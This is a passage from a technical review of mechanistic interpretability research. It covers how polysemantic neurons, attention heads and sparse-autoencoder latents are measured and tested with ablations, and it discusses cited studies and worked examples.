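To validate the score, the researchers showed people the top images for two neurons and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. Over 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two neurons' scores were almost equal and 94% when they were far apart. This is good evidence that the score tracks visual similarity, which is different from the number of concepts. A neuron that responded equally to koalas and hockey, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0 between them, would score about 0.45, the same as a neuron for one broad category whose images had an average similarity of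 0.45.

PRISM has a score for text, based on its five descriptions of each neuron. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers $d_i$, and the score is the average similarity over the ten possible pairs:

$$S=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

A low score means that the descriptions differ, which suggests a polysemantic neuron. The paper provides little validation of this score. One co-author rated six neurons or latents by hand, and the paper reports a "high correlation" without giving a figure. Latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, scored as the least polysemantic, but their descriptions averaged 0.43 in the activation test, which is worse than guessing. Similarity among a component's five descriptions is weak evidence that it carries a single factor if none of them predicts what activates it.

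### One word with several meanings

Another approach is to measure how many neurons different concepts share. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that different parts of speech shared about 38% of their most active neurons in a language model, but only about 18% of the most active latents in a sparse autoencoder. Researchers often attribute such overlap to superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that the overlap may have a simpler explanation when the inputs contain the same word. For example, a neuron that responds to both text about lenders and text about riversides may just be responding to the word "bank".

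To separate the two explanations, they compared pairs of sentences in four conditions: the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings, different words with the same meaning, and different words with different meanings. They used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of text with hand-labelled word meanings. For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the target word. They then calculated

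$$R_{\mathrm{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word only}}-M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}}-M_{\text{neither}}}$$

where each $M$ is the average similarity in one condition. If a shared word adds $w$ to the similarity and a shared meaning adds $m$, this equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$. It is 0 when they matter equally and 1 when only the word matters.

In all nine models tested (110 million to 70 billion parameters), sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. The table shows $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ for six of them. The first column of results gives it for the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them.

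| Model | Before the first layer | First layer | Lowest value in any listed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

In GPT-2, the word matters about 6.5 times as much as the meaning in the first layer and 1.8 times as much in the last. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average over all layers is 0.45, so the effect doesn't disappear with size.

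The result held on modern Wikipedia text in three models. It did not depend on which words had usable synonyms or on how different the two meanings had to be, and word frequency had little influence. The researchers also argue that the models do not merely inherit the effect from their input, because $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ is higher in the first layer than before it. But this increase appears only in the models that read from left to right, and nearly all the values listed for later layers are lower than the starting value. The results fit an effect that enters with the word and fades as the model resolves the word's meaning. In a left-to-right model, "bank" may also look the same in two sentences simply because the clue to its meaning comes later.

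Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's activations on the two meanings of a word. They called a neuron sense-selective if its activations differed by more than two standard deviations and sense-blind if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective. When they instead looked for neurons that reliably responded to a particular word, without using the meaning labels, 67% of the neurons they found were sense-blind.

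They then replaced the activations of different groups of neurons with their averages, using 53 words and 142 neurons per group. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Specificity is the difference between the effects on the two meanings.

| Effect of replacement in GPT-2 | Neurons selective for meaning A | Neurons selective for meaning B | Sense-blind neurons | Random neurons |
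|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity, meaning A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change in perplexity, meaning B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The two selective groups have an average specificity of 1.59, which is 6.6 times that of the sense-blind group and 5 times that of random neurons. The ratio to the sense-blind group varies widely, from under 3 for meaning A to over 10 for meaning B. The effects are small, but they show that some neurons matter mainly for one meaning of a word. Replacing selective neurons also changed GPT-2's overall predictions 3 to 5 times as much as replacing the other groups, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters.

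Sparse autoencoders had the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words were sense-blind, and quadrupling the number of latents made little difference. One latent was sense-blind for 232 different words, but a latent can fail to distinguish two meanings of a word without detecting the word itself. This one was active on almost half of all inputs, so it can hardly have been identifying particular words, although Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as encoding word form.

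The researchers propose two corrections. The first lowers the polysemanticity scores of neurons that detect word forms, which reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound, but it leaves most flagged neurons unexplained. The second removes 20 directions associated with word form from the activations, which reportedly cut $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ by 37% to 51%. The figures for the second correction contain an error, because the listed changes in similarity would widen the gap between the two conditions rather than narrow it.

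The distinction had some practical value. In GPT-2, classifiers that used selective neurons identified a word's meaning correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for classifiers that used sense-blind neurons. Edits restricted to selective neurons also did slightly less damage to a word's other meaning. But shared words cannot explain every polysemantic neuron. "Prime factors" and "International Coven", for example, have no word in common.

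### From responses to behaviour

Inputs that seem unrelated may still share a property that people have no name for. *DUNE* (2026) offers a partial check for this by identifying which neurons in the previous layer caused each activation and grouping activations with similar causes. If dogs and violins activate a neuron through different earlier neurons, the neuron is more likely to be responding to two separate concepts. The check is partial because a model could also recognise one concept in two ways, such as a dog by its ears or by its snout.

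Even a complete list of the inputs that activate a neuron would not show what the neuron does. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found 229 neurons in the smallest Pythia model that were good at distinguishing German from English at some point in training. For most of these neurons, removing that neuron alone had no noticeable effect on the model's loss in either language.

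One of these neurons did matter, and it had two roles. It directly raised the probability of common German tokens, and it enabled later neurons to complete common German phrases. The model learned to complete those phrases early in training without needing this neuron, and only gradually came to depend on it. The neuron was already a good detector of German before it took on the second role, so the inputs that activated it did not reveal the change.

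## How can interventions show that a component serves several behaviours?

A list of the inputs that activate a component can leave out part of its role, as it did for the German neuron in Pythia. To find the rest, researchers change the component and measure the effect on the model's output. If they ablate one component and measure one behaviour, they learn only whether the component matters for that behaviour. To learn whether it serves several, they have to measure several behaviours and compare the component with other components.

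### Setting up the test

A good test has five steps:

1. Choose behaviours that the model could have independently of each other. Adding two numbers and adding three numbers would be a poor pair, because one skill probably covers both.
2. Write inputs that need one behaviour and not the other. A numbered list of the years in which kings died would need both the rule for years and the rule for lists, so it couldn't tell them apart.
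3. Check that the intact model does well on all the inputs. If it already fails at a behaviour, ablation can't make it much worse.
4. Ablate each component in turn and measure the effect on every behaviour. This gives a table of components by behaviours.
5. Ablate random components of the same kind, matched in number and in the typical size of their activations. Removing a thousand neurons does some damage whichever ones they are, and removing a strongly active neuron usually does more than removing a quiet one.

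Researchers who pick components that seemed important on some inputs should measure those components' effects on other inputs. Otherwise some components will look important only because of chance features of the inputs used to pick them.

Here are made-up results for three components and two behaviours.

| Component removed | Questions about deaths answered with a year | Numbered lists continued correctly |
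|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| P | 40% | 89% |
| Q | 94% | 35% |
| R | 45% | 40% |
| Random components (range over 20) | 92–95% | 87–90% |

P and Q form a double dissociation, meaning that removing either component damages only its own behaviour. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning when one brain injury impairs language but not arithmetic and another does the reverse. The result for P alone would be much weaker evidence, because answering with a year might be the more fragile behaviour, which any serious damage to the model would affect first. The result for Q rules this out, because removing Q breaks the lists but doesn't affect the years.

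Removing R damages both behaviours far more than removing random components does. One should still test a few unrelated behaviours, such as spelling or translation, before concluding that R serves these two in particular. If the unrelated behaviours all get worse too, R probably does something the model needs for any text.

Accuracy can make a shared component look selective. Suppose a component adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer on both behaviours, and the intact model's log-odds are 5 on the questions and 1 on the lists. Removing the component lowers these to 3 and −1, so the probability of the right answer drops from 99% to 95% on the questions and from 73% to 27% on the lists. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it still gets every question right but gets every list wrong. The component's equal contribution to both behaviours is visible only in the log-odds.

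### Three explanations for a double effect

When an intervention on a component changes two behaviours, the component might serve both directly. But one behaviour might depend on the other, or the test inputs might mix the two. The same explanations are possible when steering a model along one direction changes two of its character traits.

Geneticists face this problem when one genetic variant is associated with two traits. In direct (or biological) pleiotropy, the variant affects each trait by its own route. In mediated pleiotropy, the variant affects one trait, which then affects the other. For example, a variant that raises cholesterol may thereby raise the risk of heart disease. In spurious pleiotropy, the variant only appears to affect both traits. This can happen when doctors misdiagnose one disease as another, or when people usually inherit the variant along with two nearby variants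 that each affect a different trait.

Holding one behaviour fixed shows whether a component affects another behaviour directly or only through the first. Suppose a model is asked "In which year did Stalin die?" and then "Was that before 1960?", and that removing R makes both answers worse. The second answer may get worse only because the model now has the wrong year. To check, one can write the correct year into the prompt and see whether removing R still makes the second answer worse. The table shows made-up results for the second question.

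| Source of the year | R intact | R removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own first answer | 85% | 55% |
| The prompt, if the effect is mediated | 95% | 94% |
| The prompt, if the effect is direct | 95% | 62% |

If $Y$ is the accuracy on the second question and $X$ is the year that the model has to work with, the two effects are

$$\text{total effect}=Y(\text{R intact})-Y(\text{R removed})$$

$$\text{direct effect}=Y(\text{R intact},\,X=1953)-Y(\text{R removed},\,X=1953)$$

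The total effect is 30 points. The direct effect is 1 point in the mediated case and 33 points in the direct case, and a value in between would mean that R has both direct and mediated effects. The comparison has to use an intact model that is also given the year, because supplying the year improves the intact model's answers too.

In the mediated case, R carries only one of the two factors. The model can still compare dates and lacks only the right date to compare.

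Many behaviours produce results that never appear in the text. In these cases, a researcher can record the activations that hold the first behaviour's result in the intact model and copy them into the ablated one. This requires knowing where the result is. The method also fails if the copied activations contain other information that the second behaviour needs, because copying them would repair both behaviours and make a direct effect look mediated.

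A spurious effect calls for better inputs, such as lists of fruit in place of lists of death dates.

A component that is too large creates a problem similar to that of neighbouring genetic variants. If ablating a thousand neurons at once disrupts two behaviours, half the neurons may serve one behaviour and half the other. The group then carries two factors, even though each neuron may carry only one.

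### Language and reasoning in large models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) filled in a table of this kind for six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: 8 on grammar and word meaning, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They chose these four domains because each depends on a different network in the human brain.

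Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are" and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model got both versions right, and only the tasks on which it did so at least 60% of the time. They then gave each neuron a score,

$$\text{score}=(z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z}$$

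where the two values of $z$ are the neuron's activations on the two versions, and the derivative measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the versions and the answer depends on its response.

For each task, the researchers selected a set of the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ablated each task's set while the model worked on each of the other tasks, for a total of 2,070 combinations. To ablate a set, they replaced its neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the problem. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

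| Neurons chosen for | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages were 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. Because all the sets in a model are the same size, the sets from other domains serve as controls. They are stricter controls than random neurons because they clearly matter for something.

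Language and reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Ablating the language neurons barely affected the other domains, and ablating the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence of a dissociation is much weaker for social reasoning. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating neurons for other social tasks did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

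The sets also overlapped little. When two tasks came from the same domain, an average of 12.9% of the neurons in their combined sets were in both, compared with 3.0% when the tasks came from different domains. Even 3.0% is well above chance, because it means that roughly 6% of the neurons in one set are also in the other, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 0.1%. These shared neurons are candidates for multi-factor components, though they might do something that every task requires, such as putting the answer in the right format.

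The experiment can't show whether individual neurons serve several behaviours, because Han and colleagues ablated whole sets of neurons rather than single ones. Even a set whose ablation impairs only language tasks could include a few neurons with other roles.

Replacing activations in this way also misses some shared roles, because it changes a neuron only if its activation differs between the two versions of a problem. A neuron that kept the model answering in English would have the same activation in both, so replacing it would have no effect, even if every task depended on that neuron.

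### Tasks on the same images

Differences between tasks can also come from differences in the inputs. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) partly avoided this by using the same photographs for four tasks and changing only the instructions. They tested two vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models had to answer questions about a photograph, transcribe the text inside a marked box, write a caption, and pick the matching caption (retrieval).

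For each task, the researchers looked for neurons that push the model towards the right answer, but do so less when the attention heads important for the task are disrupted. They took the top 1% of neurons for each task and sorted them into 15 groups according to which tasks they were important for. They used 7,000 photographs to find the neurons and another 3,000 to measure the effects of removing them. The table gives some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as the percentage by which performance fell. A negative number means performance improved.

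| Neurons important for | Questions | Transcription | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcription only | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Captions only | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Retrieval only | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| Questions and transcription | 1.3 | 9.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Questions and retrieval | 10.7 | not reported | not reported | 6.3 |
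| All four tasks | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

Transcription and captions form a double dissociation. Removing the neurons for either task damaged that task and slightly improved the other.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the other model, removing the group for questions and retrieval lowered performance by 26.0% on questions and 3.4% on retrieval. But the researchers tested retrieval by asking the model whether a caption correctly described the photograph, which is also a question about the photograph, so the two tasks are not independent behaviours. One factor, such as checking whether an object is in the picture, could explain both effects. The table leaves out this group's effect on the other two tasks, so it is also unclear how specific the damage is.

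A ranking can't replace an ablation, as the group of neurons for questions and transcription shows. These neurons ranked in the top 1% for both tasks, but removing them reduced performance on transcription much more than on questions.

The random controls are averages over 10 sets of neurons. For each task, Wang and colleagues matched the size of these sets to that of the most damaging shared group, so the number of neurons alone can't explain that group's effect. The single-task groups contain most of the important neurons but have no controls of matching size.

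Much of the apparent link between captioning and transcription was spurious and came from the choice of photographs. In LLaVA, the neurons shared by questions, transcription and captions at first seemed to matter most for captions. Removing them lowered captioning performance by 14.3%, compared with 5.0% for the neurons shared by questions and captions only. But the photographs contained text, such as signs and labels, so captioning could depend on reading. When the researchers covered the text, the drop was 4.4% for the first group and 11.0% for the second. The order also reversed in Qwen.

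Wang and colleagues also report similar patterns on three other datasets, but the largest drop in each of those four tests is identical to their figure for removing Qwen's entire top 1% on the original photographs. That looks like a copying error, so I would be cautious about this check.

### Attention heads with several functions

One of the first ablation tests of a multi-function head was done in 2023, on a small transformer with four attention layers trained on web text and code. The researchers noticed that the head attended to different things in different contexts, and wrote prompts for three of its behaviours. In induction, it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. On an indented line of code, it attends to an earlier line break with a deeper indent. Elsewhere, it attends mainly to the previous token. To ablate the head, the researchers forced it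 to attend only to a marker at the start of the text. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was right.

| Behaviour | Head intact | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Previous token | 100% | 80% |

For the previous token, the average probability of the right answer fell from 0.87 to 0.40, a larger effect than the modest drop in accuracy suggests. Accuracy again understates a component's role when the right answer starts well ahead of the alternatives. The researchers ablated the head at one position in the text at a time, and the damage was large only at positions where the head was performing the behaviour being tested. This rules out that disturbing the head anywhere would have spoiled the prediction. Comparing the head with others in the model would require ablating those heads on the same prompts.

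Most heads may be like this. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines every head in GPT-2 Small and estimates that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. The estimate comes from interpreting the heads' outputs, so these roles still need to be confirmed by testing.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in a larger language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that the head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broader range of text, it also connects the two tokens that make up a year (such as "1" and "776") and the parts of long words. The head's internal activations form a separate cluster for each behaviour, so the three are unlikely to be a single behaviour.

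Luger and colleagues suggest splitting the head into several heads with one behaviour each and checking whether together they reproduce the original. This would show whether the behaviours can exist separately. It is a more direct test than ablating the whole head, which they did not do and which would show only that the model depends on the head for all of the behaviours.

Removing a component can damage several tasks even if it has only one behaviour. Another head in the same model helps select answers to multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and follow dialogue. If removing it damaged all three, it would look like a multi-factor component. In each case, though, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues think it probably has one general behaviour, but they have looked at only a few examples and have no precise description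 to test.

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) ran an ablation test on every head in MaskGIT, a model that generates images by filling in missing pieces. They took pairs of images that differ in one factor, such as a large red square and a large blue square, and measured how similar the model's internal summaries of the two images were. They then switched off one head at a time and measured again. They counted a head as polysemantic if switching it off changed the similarity by more than a set threshold.

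The model had fewer polysemantic heads when it was also trained to predict continuous representations of the missing pieces. It also got better at combining colours, shapes and sizes in ways it had not seen in training. This fits the idea that heads which mix factors make it harder to recombine those factors, but the new objective could have caused both changes independently.

The pairs are well designed because only one factor changes at a time. The measure is less convincing because the number of polysemantic heads depends on the threshold, and a head could affect the internal summaries without affecting the image the model produces. Counting a head as multi-factor would require showing that removing it spoils, for example, both the colour and the shape of the generated object.

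### Effects that ablation can hide

Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. For example, accuracy might fall from 95% to 93% without the first, to 94% without the second, and to 20% without both. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, even if they contribute little when it is present.

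Backups can make a multi-factor component look single-factor. If component R helps a model handle both years and lists, but another component can take over the lists, removing R will damage only the handling of years. If two components each serve both behaviours but have backups for different ones, removing each in turn could produce a double dissociation, in which each removal damages only one behaviour and leaves the other intact.

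Redundancy is common, and it can hide a component's effect when only that component is removed. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 attention heads one by one in 2019 and found that most made little difference. Removing components in pairs can reveal some of these hidden effects, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the number of possible groups grows rapidly with group size. Researchers can also keep all later components at their original activations during the ablation, which prevents them from compensating. This measures the component's direct contribution to the output but leaves out its effects through those later components.

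### Effects that ablation can create

Ablation can also damage behaviours that a component doesn't serve. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, and later layers are tuned to a value of about 5. The small variations might affect only how the model handles years. Setting the neuron to zero removes these variations, but it also gives later layers a value far outside the usual range, which could disrupt every behaviour. The neuron would then look like a multi-factor component because of how the researcher ablated it.

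Setting a neuron to its average activation of 5 avoids giving it an unfamiliar value if its activation is usually near 5, but not if it is always either 0 or 10. Using the neuron's activation on another input guarantees a value the neuron actually takes, although that value may not normally occur alongside the other neurons' activations.

Han and colleagues compared all three methods in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

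| Replacement value | Language | Formal reasoning | Physical reasoning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the alternative problem | 19.6 / 0.4 | 32.9 / 2.7 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 5.6 / 1.5 |
| Average | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 1.9 / 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 / 0.7 | 6.2 / 0.7 | 3.7 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within domains than across them. Zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than one point, so it did not cause a general breakdown. These results make it less likely that the main method overlooked important shared roles, because zeroing a neuron removes its contribution even if its activation is the same in both versions of a problem.

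Within domains, however, using the alternative activation did between two and eight times as much damage as the other methods. The researchers explain that it both removes information and supplies information that points to the wrong answer. The large drops therefore show that these neurons can push the model toward wrong answers, but not that the model needs them. When the neurons only stopped carrying information, the model lost just a few points of accuracy, perhaps because other neurons could compensate.

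### Separating skills by pruning

In a pruning test, researchers delete most of a network, keep the parts that seem to matter for one behaviour, and check whether that behaviour survives and the others disappear. If every component carried a single factor, researchers should be able to preserve one behaviour without preserving the others.

The ablations by Han and colleagues suggest that this would be difficult. They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with larger and smaller sets of neurons.

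| Share of neurons ablated | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The damage within the domain kept growing up to the top 5% of neurons, so a skill depends on far more than the top 0.1%. But the additional neurons were less specialised, since the ratio between the two columns falls from about 13 to 2.6. Pruning a model down to its most specialised neurons would therefore probably remove much of the skill, and keeping enough neurons to preserve the skill would probably preserve parts of other skills too.

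Michaud and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they tried to turn general models into narrow ones. They found that skills often don't correspond exactly to a set of components that one can keep or delete. Pruning could still work better than training a small model to imitate a large one. They also tried extra training to move the wanted skill into the components they intended to keep. If that succeeds, it shows that a network can be reorganised to make a skill easier to separate, but not that the skill was separate to begin with.

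## Do sparse autoencoders and weight decompositions produce single-factor components?

Pruning keeps or deletes whole neurons and heads, so it can't separate two skills that share a neuron. Sparse autoencoders and weight decompositions instead define new components that don't have to line up with neurons or heads, in the hope that each will carry a single factor. But neither method can search for factors directly, because nobody has a list of a language model's factors. Both minimize a proxy loss, so they could return components that mix factors if those components reach an equally low loss.

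### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations $x$ of a layer. It computes a strength $f_i$ for each of its latents and then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimize

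$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps the total strength low and leaves most latents at zero on any given input. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

The three features that point 120 degrees apart in two dimensions show why this should separate features. If each input contains one of them at strength 1, four latents that point both ways along the two axes can reproduce every input exactly. But the second feature, at (−0.5, 0.87), needs two of these latents with a total strength of 1.37, while a latent in its own direction needs a strength of 1. Averaged over the three features, the total is 1.24 with latents along the axes and 1 with latents along the features, so the penalty favours latents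 along the features.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. They argue that its typical latent has a recognizable meaning, and that several latents have specific effects on the output but don't correspond to any neuron.

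Before that, Bricken and colleagues had tried to make the language model's own neurons sparse, in some cases so sparse that only one was active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons still responded to more than one feature. They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token.

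| The neuron responds to | Average loss (as in language-model training) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The usual loss for language models is lower when the neuron mixes A and B. Bricken and colleagues expect autoencoders to avoid this problem because they minimize squared error instead. In this example, however, squared error is the same whether or not the neuron mixes A and B, so minimizing it does not favour keeping the features apart.

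### Splitting, absorption and merging

The L1 penalty can also favour latents that don't match features. Suppose a network represents the months as 12 equally spaced points on a circle and finds the next month by rotating any point 30 degrees. The average total strength is 1.24 with four latents along the axes but 1 with one latent for each month, so the penalty favours the month latents. These totals are the same as for the three separate features, so the penalty can't be used to tell several features from several values of one feature.

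Researchers call this feature splitting. When an autoencoder has more latents, several narrow ones replace a broad one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for transcoders, the wide networks that imitate a layer. Even if a layer does only one simple thing to all its inputs, a transcoder can keep lowering its loss by learning ever narrower latents. Splitting spreads one factor over many latents, without combining several factors in any one of them. Removing the latent for March would leave the rule for finding the next month working for the other 11 months.

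In absorption, a specific latent represents part of what a general latent would otherwise represent. Suppose a layer represents questions about a death with the direction $g$, and adds a perpendicular direction $s$ when the death is Stalin's. The table shows the latents that two autoencoders use. Both reproduce the activations exactly.

| Question | Activations | Separate latents | With absorption |
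|---|---|---|---|
| About someone else's death | $g$ | "Death" at 1 (total 1) | "Death" at 1 (total 1) |
| About Stalin's death | $g+s$ | "Death" at 1, "Stalin" at 1 (total 2) | "Stalin's death" at 1.41 (total 1.41) |

The penalty favours the autoencoder with absorption. Its "death" latent looks general but does not activate on questions about Stalin. Its other latent points along $g+s$, so it supplies both. If the rule for answering with a year depends on $g$ and the stored fact about Stalin depends on $s$, this latent carries two factors, and removing it would disrupt both. A researcher who removed only the "death" latent would find that the model still answered with a year for Stalin, and might wrongly conclude that the latent had little to do with the rule. Arora and colleagues, citing Chanin and colleagues on absorption, count both splitting and absorption as causes of polysemanticity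 in learned features.

Autoencoders can merge independent features too. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions each appear in a fraction $p$ of inputs, always at strength 1. With one latent for each, the average total strength is $2p$. Adding a third latent for inputs that contain both features lowers the total on those inputs from 2 to 1.41, which lowers the average by about $0.59p^2$. This reduction is 15% of the original average if each feature appears in half the inputs, but only 0.3% if each appears in 1% of them, so the pressure to merge is much weaker for rare features.

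A real autoencoder's latent for Einstein may be a mixture. According to Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, a 2024 study found that its direction resembled those of latents for Germany, physics and famous people. They suggest that it points partly in the physics direction because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to it. If so, the latent has one obvious label but contributes to several behaviours.

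A sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards short descriptions of activations. These descriptions coincide with single features when features are rare and seldom occur together. Because the loss takes no account of what the rest of the model does with the activations, even a latent that represents exactly one feature could still carry several behavioural factors, such as answering questions about deaths with a year and answering them in a sombre tone. This may be one reason why at most about a tenth of the autoencoder components in Matena and Raffel's study were tuned to a single prediction.

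### Sparse circuits of neurons

People often justify autoencoders by saying that behaviour depends on too many neurons to analyse, but only a few latents. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's preference for the right verb, and selected the neurons that contribute most. They called these neurons a circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

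Let $m(C)$ be the preference for the right verb when the neurons in circuit $C$ work normally and all others stay at their average activations. If $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ an empty circuit, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and all the others working normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can produce the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour disappears without it. A representation is sparse in this sense if a small circuit comes close to both values.

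Circuits of about 200 neurons achieved near-perfect scores and were as sparse as circuits built from the latents of Llama Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents because researchers had treated a layer's final output as its "neurons" and used a less accurate method of estimating contributions. Measuring the neurons directly after their activation function, before the layer mixes them, made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate estimation method closed the remaining gap. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

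Each neuron in a small circuit may still have more than one function. The experiment measured only agreement, so a neuron that also helped continue numbered lists would have scored just as well. The selection method wouldn't detect that second function either, because it scores each neuron by how much its activation changes between the singular and plural versions of a sentence.

Simple counting suggests that many neurons must be shared. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons of this kind. If every behaviour needed 200 neurons of its own, there would be room for only about 2,300 behaviours. A language model has probably learned far more than that, given how many separate facts it can recall. (The limit would be somewhat higher if circuits contain fewer distinct neurons, since the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the text.)

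If neurons that respond to several unrelated things can form circuits this small, a small circuit of latents is no evidence that each latent carries a single factor. Neurons also have one advantage over latents because they are exact parts of the model, while an autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained.

### Dividing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights instead of the activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the full list of a network's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each as long as $\theta$ itself. Training has three aims:

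- **Faithfulness:** the components must add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network should need few components for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keeps only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component should contain as little machinery as possible. APD measures this by rank. A weight matrix of rank 1 reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, and a matrix of rank 2 reads and writes two.

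An autoencoder can add a latent for each month, but splitting a rotation in a weight decomposition is harder because faithfulness requires the components to add up to the original rotation.

The other two aims amount to describing the network's work on each input in as few bits as possible. Naming an active component takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and each unit of its rank costs another $\alpha$ bits, where the researcher chooses $\alpha$. Now suppose two parts of the network each have rank 1. Merging them into one component saves $\log_2 C$ bits whenever an input needs both, but wastes $\alpha$ bits whenever it needs only one. Merging therefore shortens the description if

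$$P(\text{both})\,\log_2 C>P(\text{exactly one})\,\alpha$$

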